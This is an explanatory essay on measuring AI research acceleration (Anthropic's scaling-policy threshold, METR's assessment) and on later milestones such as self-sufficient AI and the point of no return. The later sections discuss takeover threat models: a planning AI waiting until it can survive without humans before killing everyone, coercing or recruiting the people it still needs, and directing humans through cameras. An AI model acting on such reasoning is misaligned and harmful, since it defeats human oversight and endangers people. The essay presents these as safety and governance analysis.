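The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July gives two ways to cross its threshold for automated research. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, for which Anthropic must "observe or expect" that AI's overall capabilities are improving at double the normal rate.

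The normal rate is either the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is faster. It must also be plausible that automation, and not just more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

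Anthropic explains "double" with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much compute and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined effect of nine times as much compute. Fitting two such years of progress into one would have the effect of 81 times as much. If compute still only triples that year, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which normally takes three years. Algorithms therefore have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double.

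An earlier version of the policy, from February 2026, described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic acknowledged that readers could take this to mean doubling either AI progress or the productivity of researchers, and in April it specified AI progress. Doubling progress probably requires far more than doubling productivity. The current wording also omits the 2018–2024 dates, so anyone applying it now has to decide when AI's help with research became significant.

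In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reached the "high" level for self-improvement if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reached the "critical" level if it was a superhuman research scientist or sped up AI research enough.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI's critical level, April 2025 |
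|---|---|---|
| What must speed up | Progress in AI's overall capabilities | Progress from one generation of models to the next |
| Baseline | The pace without significant help from AI | The pace in 2024 |
| Cut-off | 2 times | 5 times |
| Evidence | Observed or expected | Sustained for several months |

OpenAI's example of a generation was the improvement from its o1 model to o3, which would take about four weeks at five times the 2024 pace. The baseline year is fixed, but OpenAI could change what counts as a generation, since it decides what to release and what to call it. The two thresholds also had very different consequences. At the critical level, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic doesn't promise to stop at its threshold, but it plans ambitious security research, tests of its models' behaviour, and detailed logs of its own AI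 development that AI systems would search for signs of trouble.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff interviewed some fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of the company's models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says the evaluators worked from records and didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

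METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has clear instructions and an answer that someone can grade. News reports tended to omit that the finding was about well-specified tasks. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens by describing Anthropic as developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

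The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index works a little like grading students who sat different exams. It estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so a model doesn't have to take every test. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online guide, reports that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To detect a change of pace, analysts fit two straight lines to the scores over time and compare their slopes:

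**acceleration = points gained per year after the break ÷ points gained per year before it**

METR put the break at October 2025 and got 1.9, but other reasonable choices gave quite different answers.

| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5–2.8 times |
| Range across other choices of method | 1.1–2.9 times |
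| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes mostly from the scale, because a point on the index isn't a natural unit like a metre. If the hardest tests are further apart in difficulty than the analysts assume, the newest models have improved more than their scores suggest. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

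Anthropic's unreleased models strengthened the evidence for a lasting increase in the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump in early 2026, followed by progress at the old rate. The internal models continue the faster trend. METR dated the internal models by when most Anthropic employees could use them, to place them on the same timeline as public releases.

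METR's estimate of about two also rests on evidence it could not publish. Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could still report its main conclusions and where redactions affected them. Not everyone on the team agreed on a doubling, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

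### How Anthropic came to declare the threshold crossed

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. The private version was less definite. Brinsa describes its central estimate as a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true speedup was more than two times.

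METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair, because nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Readers told only that the figure was below the cut-off would have thought the margin was much larger than it was.

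METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though it agrees with Anthropic that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

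Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and its account changed across three versions of its prospectus. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, judging by its "overall rate of progress" and the models it expected to build. It said the decision did not rest on what it had observed from current models.

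In a safety report published one day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the report's judgment concerns a single model, while the other statement concerns where Anthropic's research is heading. But someone who read only the report could reasonably have concluded that the threshold had not yet been crossed.

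The declaration had little immediate effect. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic commits at this threshold to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap. In the policy, Anthropic describes such goals as public targets, not "hard commitments". Anthropic had launched the ambitious security projects by April.

### Separating AI's help from everything else

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. The new pace is then twice the old one but only 1.67 times what Anthropic could expect without AI, and Anthropic's policy requires it to be double both. On a strict reading, METR's central figures therefore fall short of the threshold, although a crossing is well within METR's margin of error.

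Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she compares the new pace only with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and asks whether AI plausibly caused the doubling. Her test is a natural summary of the policy, but it omits the policy's comparison with the pace Anthropic would now expect without AI.

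The 80% figure is itself uncertain. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models as the explanation. Researchers also use compute to test ideas, however, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have bought more of it as AI helped researchers come up with more experiments. Tadepalli uses this formula:

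**software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45**

Labour here means the combined work of people and AI. If labour doubles and compute stays the same, progress rises by about 46%. If both double, progress doubles, and compute accounts for a little under half of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%.

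People could accept this arithmetic and still disagree about how much to attribute to AI. If Anthropic bought the compute only because AI had produced so many ideas to test, AI also indirectly caused the compute's contribution. But someone who wants to know what would happen if regulators restricted compute for experiments should count that contribution separately. Hiring makes attribution harder still, since one Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor.

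AI progress may also have become easier for a time. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) attributes some of the acceleration to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. The blogger nostalgebraist argues more specifically, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's doubled about a year later, so it may have made the same improvement late.

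The timing fits, and Epoch AI had also found a clear acceleration across several measures around the first reasoning models. This explanation would also help account for why METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes all developers, though METR offers others, such as Anthropic's models being less tuned to benchmarks. METR thinks factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025. The dispute is mainly about why the faster pace continued through 2026, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence on that.

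### Why lines of code overstate the acceleration

Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's new code in September 2026, according to the company's prospectus. This share is easy to understand and count, but it is a poor measure of the pace of research. If planning, checking and correcting the AI's code took people as long as doing all the work themselves, research would go no faster. The share also can't rise above 100%, so it would barely change as AI went from writing code under people's direction to doing research on its own.

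The amount of code is a poor measure too. Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, while METR estimated that progress had only doubled. This is partly because coding is only one of a researcher's tasks. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, even instant coding would only double their overall speed.

In a discussion of a post by METR's Thomas Kwa on the same question, a reader observed that under such a strict bottleneck, researchers who allocated their time well wouldn't even produce more than twice as much code, because they couldn't use the extra code until they had done the other work. A much larger increase suggests that AI is also speeding up the other work, or that code has become so easy to produce that people write programs that once wouldn't have seemed worth the time.

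Staff estimates of their own productivity have a similar problem. In informal emoji polls on Anthropic's internal chat, employees estimated an average speed-up of about 12 times from the best internal model. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In METR's (2026) broader survey of AI use, published in May, participants reported a median speed-up of 3 times, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. Someone who writes three reports in the time one used to take may not produce three times the value, because the extra two may not have been worth writing before.

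Cotra shows that the employees' answer could nevertheless be consistent with METR's. Overall progress comes partly from training compute, which AI isn't speeding up, so better methods must arrive perhaps 2–3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding those methods takes labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and compute for experiments stays the same, labour must increase by the square of that speedup, or 4–9 times. Each discovery also makes the next one harder, which raises the required increase to perhaps 10 times.

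This estimate depends heavily on its assumptions, and Tadepalli's argument about extra experiments would lower it. But it shows why Anthropic had to fix its February wording. If doubling researchers' productivity had been enough to meet the threshold, the company would have crossed it long before its progress doubled.

### What the normal pace means once everyone uses AI

One part of Anthropic's baseline, the pace of a past period, will change only if the data are corrected. METR's comparison with March 2024 to October 2025 could therefore be repeated in 2030 with the same starting point, much like a fixed-year basket of work. The other part, the pace Anthropic would expect today without AI, is a guess because AI research is no longer done without AI.

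Programmers already used AI in 2024, during METR's comparison period. If it was making progress 10% faster then, the pace without AI would have been about 0.91 times the recorded pace. Progress at 1.9 times the recorded pace would therefore be 2.09 times the pace without AI. This small correction would move the estimate from below the threshold to above it.

Experiments could show how fast people work without AI, but they are becoming harder to run. METR used to randomly assign developers' tasks to be done with or without AI and compare how long they took. METR (2026) reported in February that the results had become unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Those who still agree may be the ones who gain least from AI, and they may hold back the tasks it would help with most.

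Using a more recent baseline would be simpler but would hide a lasting speedup. If the pace of progress doubled in 2026 and then stayed there, a company that compared each year with the previous one would report a twofold acceleration in 2026 and none in 2027. Its research would still be moving twice as fast as before 2026, leaving half as much time for safety work between model generations.

### The multiplier in AI 2027

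*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, popularized a different measure of research speed, the "AI R&D progress multiplier". The scenario follows a fictional company that uses AI to develop better AI. The company's multiplier is 1.5 if it makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it.

| Date in the scenario | Multiplier |
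|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | 3 |
| March 2027 | 4 |
| September 2027 | 50 |

METR's doubling can't be entered directly in this table, because the multiplier excludes progress from larger training runs. Cotra's estimate that better methods are arriving 2–3 times as fast is a closer match. A threefold speedup would put Anthropic in October 2026 about three months ahead of the scenario, and a twofold speedup would put it roughly on schedule. Mowshowitz thinks the real pace is several months ahead.

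The multiplier also compares the company's pace of progress with what it would be at the same moment without AI, rather than with its pace in a past period. Suppose the easiest discoveries have run out, and people without AI would now progress at half their old pace. A multiplier of 2 would then only restore the old pace. Anthropic's threshold would not be crossed, because its policy also requires double the fastest earlier pace.

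Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore have to assume how human research would have continued without AI. At a multiplier of 1.5, researchers can make a reasonable guess because they can remember working without AI. At a multiplier of 50, one year of research with AI equals fifty years without it, and nobody knows what people would have discovered by themselves in that time. The multiplier can describe a scenario, but it would be hard to hold a company to a threshold of 50.

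### A company as its own judge

METR's reviews give some idea of how well Anthropic judges itself. In May 2026, METR reviewed the company's February risk report and found the report's evidence inadequate (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence. In August, METR again objected more to how Anthropic presented its evidence than to its conclusion about risk.

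Both reviews added to what the public knew, but both depended on Anthropic's cooperation. The company chose what to share and what METR could publish. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, has had the power to approve the company's choice of reviewers and request further reviews. That makes it harder for Anthropic to pick a friendly reviewer, but readers still can't see the evidence. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

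Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said they protected details that could help other laboratories go faster. This is a safety concern as well as a commercial one. An evaluator could address it by giving the full evidence to a government body in confidence. Redwood Research suggests in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that an outside organisation also run the staff surveys, and that Anthropic's leaders give their own estimates using a precise definition.

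Anthropic declared the threshold crossed, which counts against the suspicion that a company will always find a reason not to. But it had little to lose by doing so, since it did not have to stop anything, and staying silent carried a legal risk because investors can sue a company that leaves important facts out of a prospectus. A threshold that required a halt would test a company's honesty much more.

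If a threshold is meant as a warning, it makes sense to treat it as crossed once a company expects to cross it. Benchmarks measure models that already exist, so by the time they show a faster trend, the research behind it is months old. A company that waited for certainty would start preparing only after it had reached the faster pace. METR's main estimate compares a whole year with the period before it, and if progress doubled, that year contained two years' worth of new abilities at the earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

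The drawback is that outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a record. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't specify which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, and METR could not publish the forecasts it saw. So if progress slows in 2027, Anthropic will be able to say that it expected the acceleration later. Anthropic could make its forecast checkable by giving an evaluator a sealed copy that states the index it will use, the expected score and the date, to be published after that date.

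## An AI population that could survive without people

In *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), an essay prompted by arguments over whether AGI had already arrived, Ajeya Cotra proposes a threshold that AI would cross only when it no longer needed people. The world's AI systems, with their chips, power supply and robots, would be a self-sufficient population if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. AI could double the pace of a company's research without meeting this test, if people still ran the power stations and chip factories its models depend on.

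In January 2026, Cotra thought an AI population that could survive without people might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. Most people can picture this threshold more easily than one based on "most cognitive tasks", and its meaning shouldn't change as people get used to AI. But nobody can test whether an AI population would survive without people, and AI could take power before it reached that point.

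### What AI would have to do alone

AI would first have to keep its existing machines running. Chips fail and power lines come down, so robots would have to repair and eventually replace everything the AI relied on, including the robots themselves.

The AI would also have to make more copies of itself. At first it could run more copies on the same chips by making its code more efficient or training smaller models to do the same work, but Cotra expects those gains to run out. Robots would then have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and put up buildings and power plants for the new chips.

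Over a longer period, the AI would run short of some materials and have to find substitutes. It might have to cope with heat and pollution from its own industry, and with rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would take science far beyond what humans know, and that the AI might end up running on microscopic machines that copy themselves within hours, as bacteria do. According to a footnote in the original post in Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, growth has to continue only until it approaches hard physical limits.

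The definition sets no minimum size for the population, but even a small population that runs on modern chips needs a long supply chain of mines, chemical plants and machine makers.

### Ability and deployment

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had already proposed a similar definition of AGI. In a post reproduced by Coinlive, he describes it as AI that could continue civilisation by itself if all humans disappeared and it had robot bodies. He thinks many people have this in mind when they feel that today's AI isn't yet AGI, because it is still a tool that constantly needs human input rather than a self-sufficient form of life. He sets a higher threshold for superintelligence, the point at which people no longer add anything by taking part, as in chess.

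Buterin's definition is based on capability and assumes that the robot bodies exist, while Cotra's depends on which robots and factories actually exist. If AI could maintain every power plant but people still did the work, it might meet Buterin's definition but not Cotra's.

Cotra calls this dependence on deployment "a feature rather than a bug". She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as they can, because it would be faster and cheaper. They don't face the regulation that slows AI in medicine, and an AI company could take over a supplier's work if the supplier was slow to automate. Cotra therefore doubts that adoption within the industry would lag ability by more than a couple of years. Someone who expects a lag of decades disagrees with her about something important, which would not show up in a forecast of ability alone.

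Because the new definition counts deployment, a forecaster also can't blame slow adoption for a missed date, as Cotra's growth-based definition allowed. But Cotra accepts that AI without enough robots at the start might still find a creative way to keep the power on after people died, so a judge would have to estimate what it could build in time.

### Ten years or fifty

The journalist Timothy B. Lee debated the forecast with Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee's median estimate for the arrival of self-sufficient AI is fifty years. He gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years and a 10–20% chance of never arriving.

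Much of their disagreement is about robots. Lee thinks today's humanoid robots lack hands as dexterous as human hands and bodies that work for years without expensive repairs. He once wrote that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere because they already worked well, but six years later they hadn't. Cotra suspects that software limits humanoid robots more than their bodies do. If so, better AI could make use of robots that factories already know how to build.

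Cotra talks of AI needing millions of robots, and Lee of 100 million to a billion. This difference has a fairly small effect on the timing if production grows quickly. Suppose factories make 10,000 usable robots this year and double production every year. If none wear out, ten years of production gives about 10 million robots, and seventeen years gives more than a billion. A hundredfold difference in the number needed therefore adds only seven years. Lee's figure of fifty years depends much more on how long it takes to develop a robot worth mass-producing.

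Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this work by then, because automating it is profitable, and that more capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. The AI would have to learn it before its existing chips wore out.

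Two people who agree that AI can do most cognitive tasks might not notice that their forecasts for when it could survive without people differ by forty years. Cotra expects that many who say AGI is already here would find her ten-year forecast crazy. Defining the milestone as survival without people also gives both sides evidence to watch for. Lee would move his date earlier if cheap, durable humanoid robots spread quickly, and Cotra would move hers later if general-purpose robotics stagnated. She also considers a second route, in which superintelligent AI designs tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Counting humanoid robots would give no warning of that.

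### A stable standard that nobody can apply

Cotra's threshold is fixed because it requires AI to be able to survive with zero people. OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" changes as people move into jobs that machines can't do, but new human jobs don't affect whether AI could survive without humans. A judge in 2050 could therefore apply the same test as one in 2026, however ordinary AI had become.

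The judge would struggle to answer it. A company could send its staff home and let AI run a chip factory for a month, but that wouldn't show what happens when a part fails after five years. The factory would also still get chemicals and spare parts from suppliers that employ people. Even if every factory passed such a trial separately, they might not all keep running if everyone disappeared at once. Buterin concedes that his own version would be very hard to measure.

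Cotra expects a period in which AI does most of the research, robots are common, and people still do scattered tasks, but nobody is sure how replaceable those people are. This period could be long on Lee's view, because he expects firms to automate 95–99% of a job with specialised machines and hire someone for the rest. A forecast that AI will be self-sufficient by 2036 could then still be disputed well after 2036, especially as Cotra doesn't name anyone to decide whether it came true.

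The threshold is closely connected to the danger that AI deliberately kills everyone, because an AI that did so before it was self-sufficient would destroy itself too. This is a good reason to expect an AI that plans ahead to wait, but it doesn't guarantee safety until then. An AI might misjudge its readiness or not care about surviving, and people could use a much weaker AI to help make a pathogen.

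AI could also control the world while people still did the physical work. Lee can imagine AI making all the important decisions and directing people through cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra agrees that AI might take over before it was self-sufficient, and warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before introducing safety measures.

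### Counting the people AI still needs

Cotra told Lee that full self-sufficiency was "a pretty late milestone" and suggested tracking how many people AI still needs. She guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI trying to take over might be able to coerce or recruit all of them. Lee doubts that the number could fall so low before robots can do nearly everything, because the remaining tasks are spread around the world. For example, if AI needs a mineral from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine.

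Researchers could estimate the number by going through the supply chain and recording what people do at each stage, starting with large chipmakers such as TSMC in Taiwan. The estimate would be rough, but it would show the number falling long before it reached zero.

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides progress toward full automation into three stages, based on what would happen to a sector's output without people.

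| Stage | Result of removing people |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Output falls sharply, but for the first time not to zero |
| Parity | Output falls by no more than it would without AI |
| Supremacy | Output rises |

Farming hasn't even reached the first stage. Cotra guesses that yields would fall by well over 90% without modern machinery, but they would fall by 100% without people, because people have to drive the tractors that plant and harvest. Chess has reached the last stage, since a human partner only slows a computer down.

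Cotra applies the stages separately to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything from chip factories to power plants. Bare self-sufficiency roughly corresponds to adequacy in production. For research, she expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years later and supremacy within another year. So a forecaster's date for "automated AI research" could be two years away or five, depending on which stage they mean.

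The first stage is also the hardest to notice. When AI can just barely do research without people, no company will hand its research over to AI, because people and AI together will still do far better. Cotra thinks AI probably hasn't reached that stage, but says she wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that it had.

### The point of no return

Even the earliest of these stages might come too late for someone deciding what to do about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who criticised GDP as a warning sign for the same reason, proposed a different date in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. His point of no return is the day when people working to reduce AI risk "lose the ability to significantly reduce" it.

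Kokotajlo was thinking partly of people planning their careers. A student who wants to work on AI safety and is considering a six-year degree needs to know whether the work could still make a difference afterwards. The year in which AI seizes power doesn't answer that, because the outcome may have become unavoidable long before. Kokotajlo gives three examples:

- A developer has a superhuman AI that it keeps contained because nobody knows how to make it safe. Rivals will soon release their own, and there is no time to persuade them not to.
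- Weaker AI systems spread through the economy and improve faster than safety methods do. They make so much money that politicians can no longer slow them down.
- AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that nobody can get governments to take the risk seriously.

In the third example, AI might be decades from running a chip factory, so the point of no return can come much earlier than self-sufficiency. That point is also more directly useful for deciding when to act. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kokotajlo quotes, likewise recommends focusing on the time when people can still do something about a catastrophe.

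The point of no return is also much harder to observe, because it depends on what people could still have achieved if they had tried. Self-sufficiency depends on machines and supplies that investigators could at least inspect. A reader who reviewed Kokotajlo's post compared the point of no return to catching a falling ball in a net, where the moment it becomes too late depends on the strength of the net as well as on the ball. Similarly, a government might still be able to change the outcome years after a small charity had lost its chance.

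The reviewer also doubted that there would be any single date, since people may have lost a little influence when OpenAI was founded and a little more at many other moments going back centuries. Kokotajlo had mentioned in the post that influence might fade over several years. He replied that he measures the loss from the influence people have now, so the date comes when most of that influence is gone.

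That reply gives the definition a moving baseline. Suppose influence halves every two years, and the point of no return is the loss of 90% of it. That loss takes about six and a half years from any starting point, so someone asking in 2020 would put the date in 2026, and someone asking in 2026 would put it in 2032. Each would be right by their own baseline, and the point of no return would always be in the future. To compare forecasts, people would have to fix the starting year, the group whose influence counts, and the share of that influence it must lose.

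*What’s going on with ‘crunch time’?*, a 2023 post, suggests looking at all the decisions that affect how advanced AI turns out. The important ones might fall close together, be spread over decades, or lie mostly in the past, and they may come at different times for people in government and at AI companies. This approach fits gradual change better than a single date does, but it is harder to plan with, because planners have to work out which decisions matter and when each will be made.

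Political influence can recover after it fades. In the comments on *AI timelines and points of no return*, one reader objected to a version of the point of no return in which people could still switch AI off but governments no longer had the will to do it. The reader argued that political will comes and goes, so its absence today doesn't prevent its return. The essayist answered that the point comes only when institutions depend so heavily on AI interests that no independent will to govern remains. The two then disagreed about whether a single G20 country could still lead an effort to stop superintelligence or whether that chance had already passed.

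This uncertainty matters less to a student than to a regulator. The student only has to judge whether six years is probably too long, and can act on a rough answer even if nobody else accepts it.

### Starting from the consequence

Cotra and Kokotajlo each derive a threshold from a consequence they care about. Cotra asks what AI would need to outlive humanity, and Kokotajlo asks when efforts to prevent disaster would stop working. Definitions of AGI usually start from human abilities instead, so they don't by themselves explain why the date when AI matches those abilities should matter.

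A threshold derived this way can still be useless in law, because the law has to apply before the harm occurs. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* suggests, purely as illustrations, that a ban on AGI could cover the ability to replicate autonomously or to acquire resources on a large scale. Evaluators could test whether a model can copy itself to new computers and pay for them without help. AI would need far more than this to survive without people, but evaluators can run the test while people can still act on the result.

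Another drawback is that a threshold built around one consequence may be of little use to people who worry about a different one. If Lee is right, machines could do 99% of many jobs for years while AI still needed people for the rest. A labour ministry that waited for self-sufficiency would miss most of the change it should prepare for. Someone who fears that a small group will use AI to seize power needs to know when AI can replace soldiers and officials, and has little reason to care whether it can mine quartz. Kokotajlo's date is narrower still, because it depends on the influence of people trying to reduce AI risk.

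Each of these people would do better with their own threshold, but their forecasts would then be about different events. A ministry that expects mass job losses by 2032 and a safety researcher who expects self-sufficient AI by 2036 may agree about how fast AI is improving, but they couldn't tell that from each other's dates.
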